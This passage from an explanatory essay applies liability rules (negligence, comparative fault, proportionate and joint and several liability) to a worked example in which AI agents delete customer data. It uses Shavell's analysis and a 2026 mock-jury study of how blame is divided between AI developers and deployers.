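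Under a *negligence* rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court treats the better model as reasonable care, the developer can spend $4,000 on it or keep the old model and expect to pay $10,000, so it chooses the better model. The deployer bears the remaining losses and therefore chooses careful permissions. Comparative fault has the same result in the version Shavell analyses, in which a party pays for everything if only it was careless, and the two parties share the loss if both were.

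| Rule | Model | Permissions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer always pays | Old | Careful | $14,000 |
| Developer always pays | Better | Loose | $12,000 |
| Developer always pays a quarter | Old | Careful | $14,000 |
| Negligence | Better | Careful | $10,000 |
| Comparative fault | Better | Careful | $10,000 |
| Developer pays unless the deployer was careless | Better | Careful | $10,000 |

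The table assumes that customers don't pay extra for safety and that courts make no mistakes. Under negligence, a court has to know what the developer did and what it should have done. Shavell points out in a 2005 survey that if a court can't observe some part of a company's care, negligence gives the company no reason to take that kind of care. Since a court can inspect a tool's safeguards more easily than a model's training, negligence may give developers little reason to improve the model itself.

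A developer that pays unless the deployer was careless has a reason to make any change that reduces deletions, even one a court couldn't see. The court only has to judge the permissions. But Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. At a dollar for each dollar, delivering the $2,000 in expected compensation would cost another $2,000, raising the total to $12,000.

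This rule also depends on most deployers being careful, but in most of the known incidents the deployer had made some mistake with access. Suppose 80 percent of deployers stay careless whatever the law says. The developer would owe them nothing, so the better model would save it $8,000 for only one deployer in five, or $1,600 per deployer on average. It wouldn't spend $4,000 to save $1,600, so the result would be the same as under deployer-only blame.

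Comparative fault copes much better with careless deployers. If the developer had to pay 33 percent of their losses, as Tesla did in the Benavides case, keeping the old model would cost it

0.8 × 33% × $40,000 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $12,560

per deployer on average. The better model would still be well worth $4,000.

Shavell mentions that making the injurer pay the state, while the victim bears its own loss, would also make both sides careful, because each would face the full cost of an accident. In the example, both would take care and the total would be $10,000. But the deployer would get no compensation for reporting a deletion, and the developer would save $1 million if nobody reported it.

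### When the deployer can't pay

So far the deployer has been the victim, but if the $1,000,000 loss falls on its customers instead, it may be unable to pay for it. If the deployer has only $100,000, it expects to pay 4 percent of that, or $4,000 a year, with loose permissions. With careful permissions, it would spend $4,000 and still expect to pay $1,000. Loose permissions are cheaper for the deployer, so making it alone liable would leave the total at $40,000.

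A developer that shares the fault could cover some or all of the gap, depending on the rule for dividing damages. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. If a jury found the developer 33 percent at fault, the victims would collect $330,000 from it and $100,000 from the deployer. Under *joint and several liability*, they could demand the full damages from either defendant, so the developer would also pay the remaining $570,000.

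The developer has a reason to supply the $4,000 model under either rule. With the old model, it would expect to pay $13,200 a year under proportionate liability and $36,000 under joint liability. The choice of rule would matter more if the fix were expensive. If the better model cost $20,000 per deployer, it would still be worth building because it would prevent $32,000 of losses, but the developer would build it only under joint liability.

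Either rule depends on juries giving the developer its proper share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each participant read two of four invented cases, one of them about lost data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company offering the AI system and the system itself. About 36 percent of participants gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide it again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a participant had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user rather than all going to the company.

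The wide range makes the size of this effect uncertain, and the company in these cases represented both the developer and whoever offered its model to the public. But if real juries do the same, developers will pay less than their conduct deserves and have less reason to fix their models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less compensation when blame is misplaced.

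Joint liability has a drawback for small deployers. In an example from the same paper, a defendant that is 1 percent at fault can end up paying $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because it has more money than the defendant that is 98 percent at fault. A developer facing this risk might require its customers to carry insurance, or might stop selling agents to businesses as small as the bookshop.
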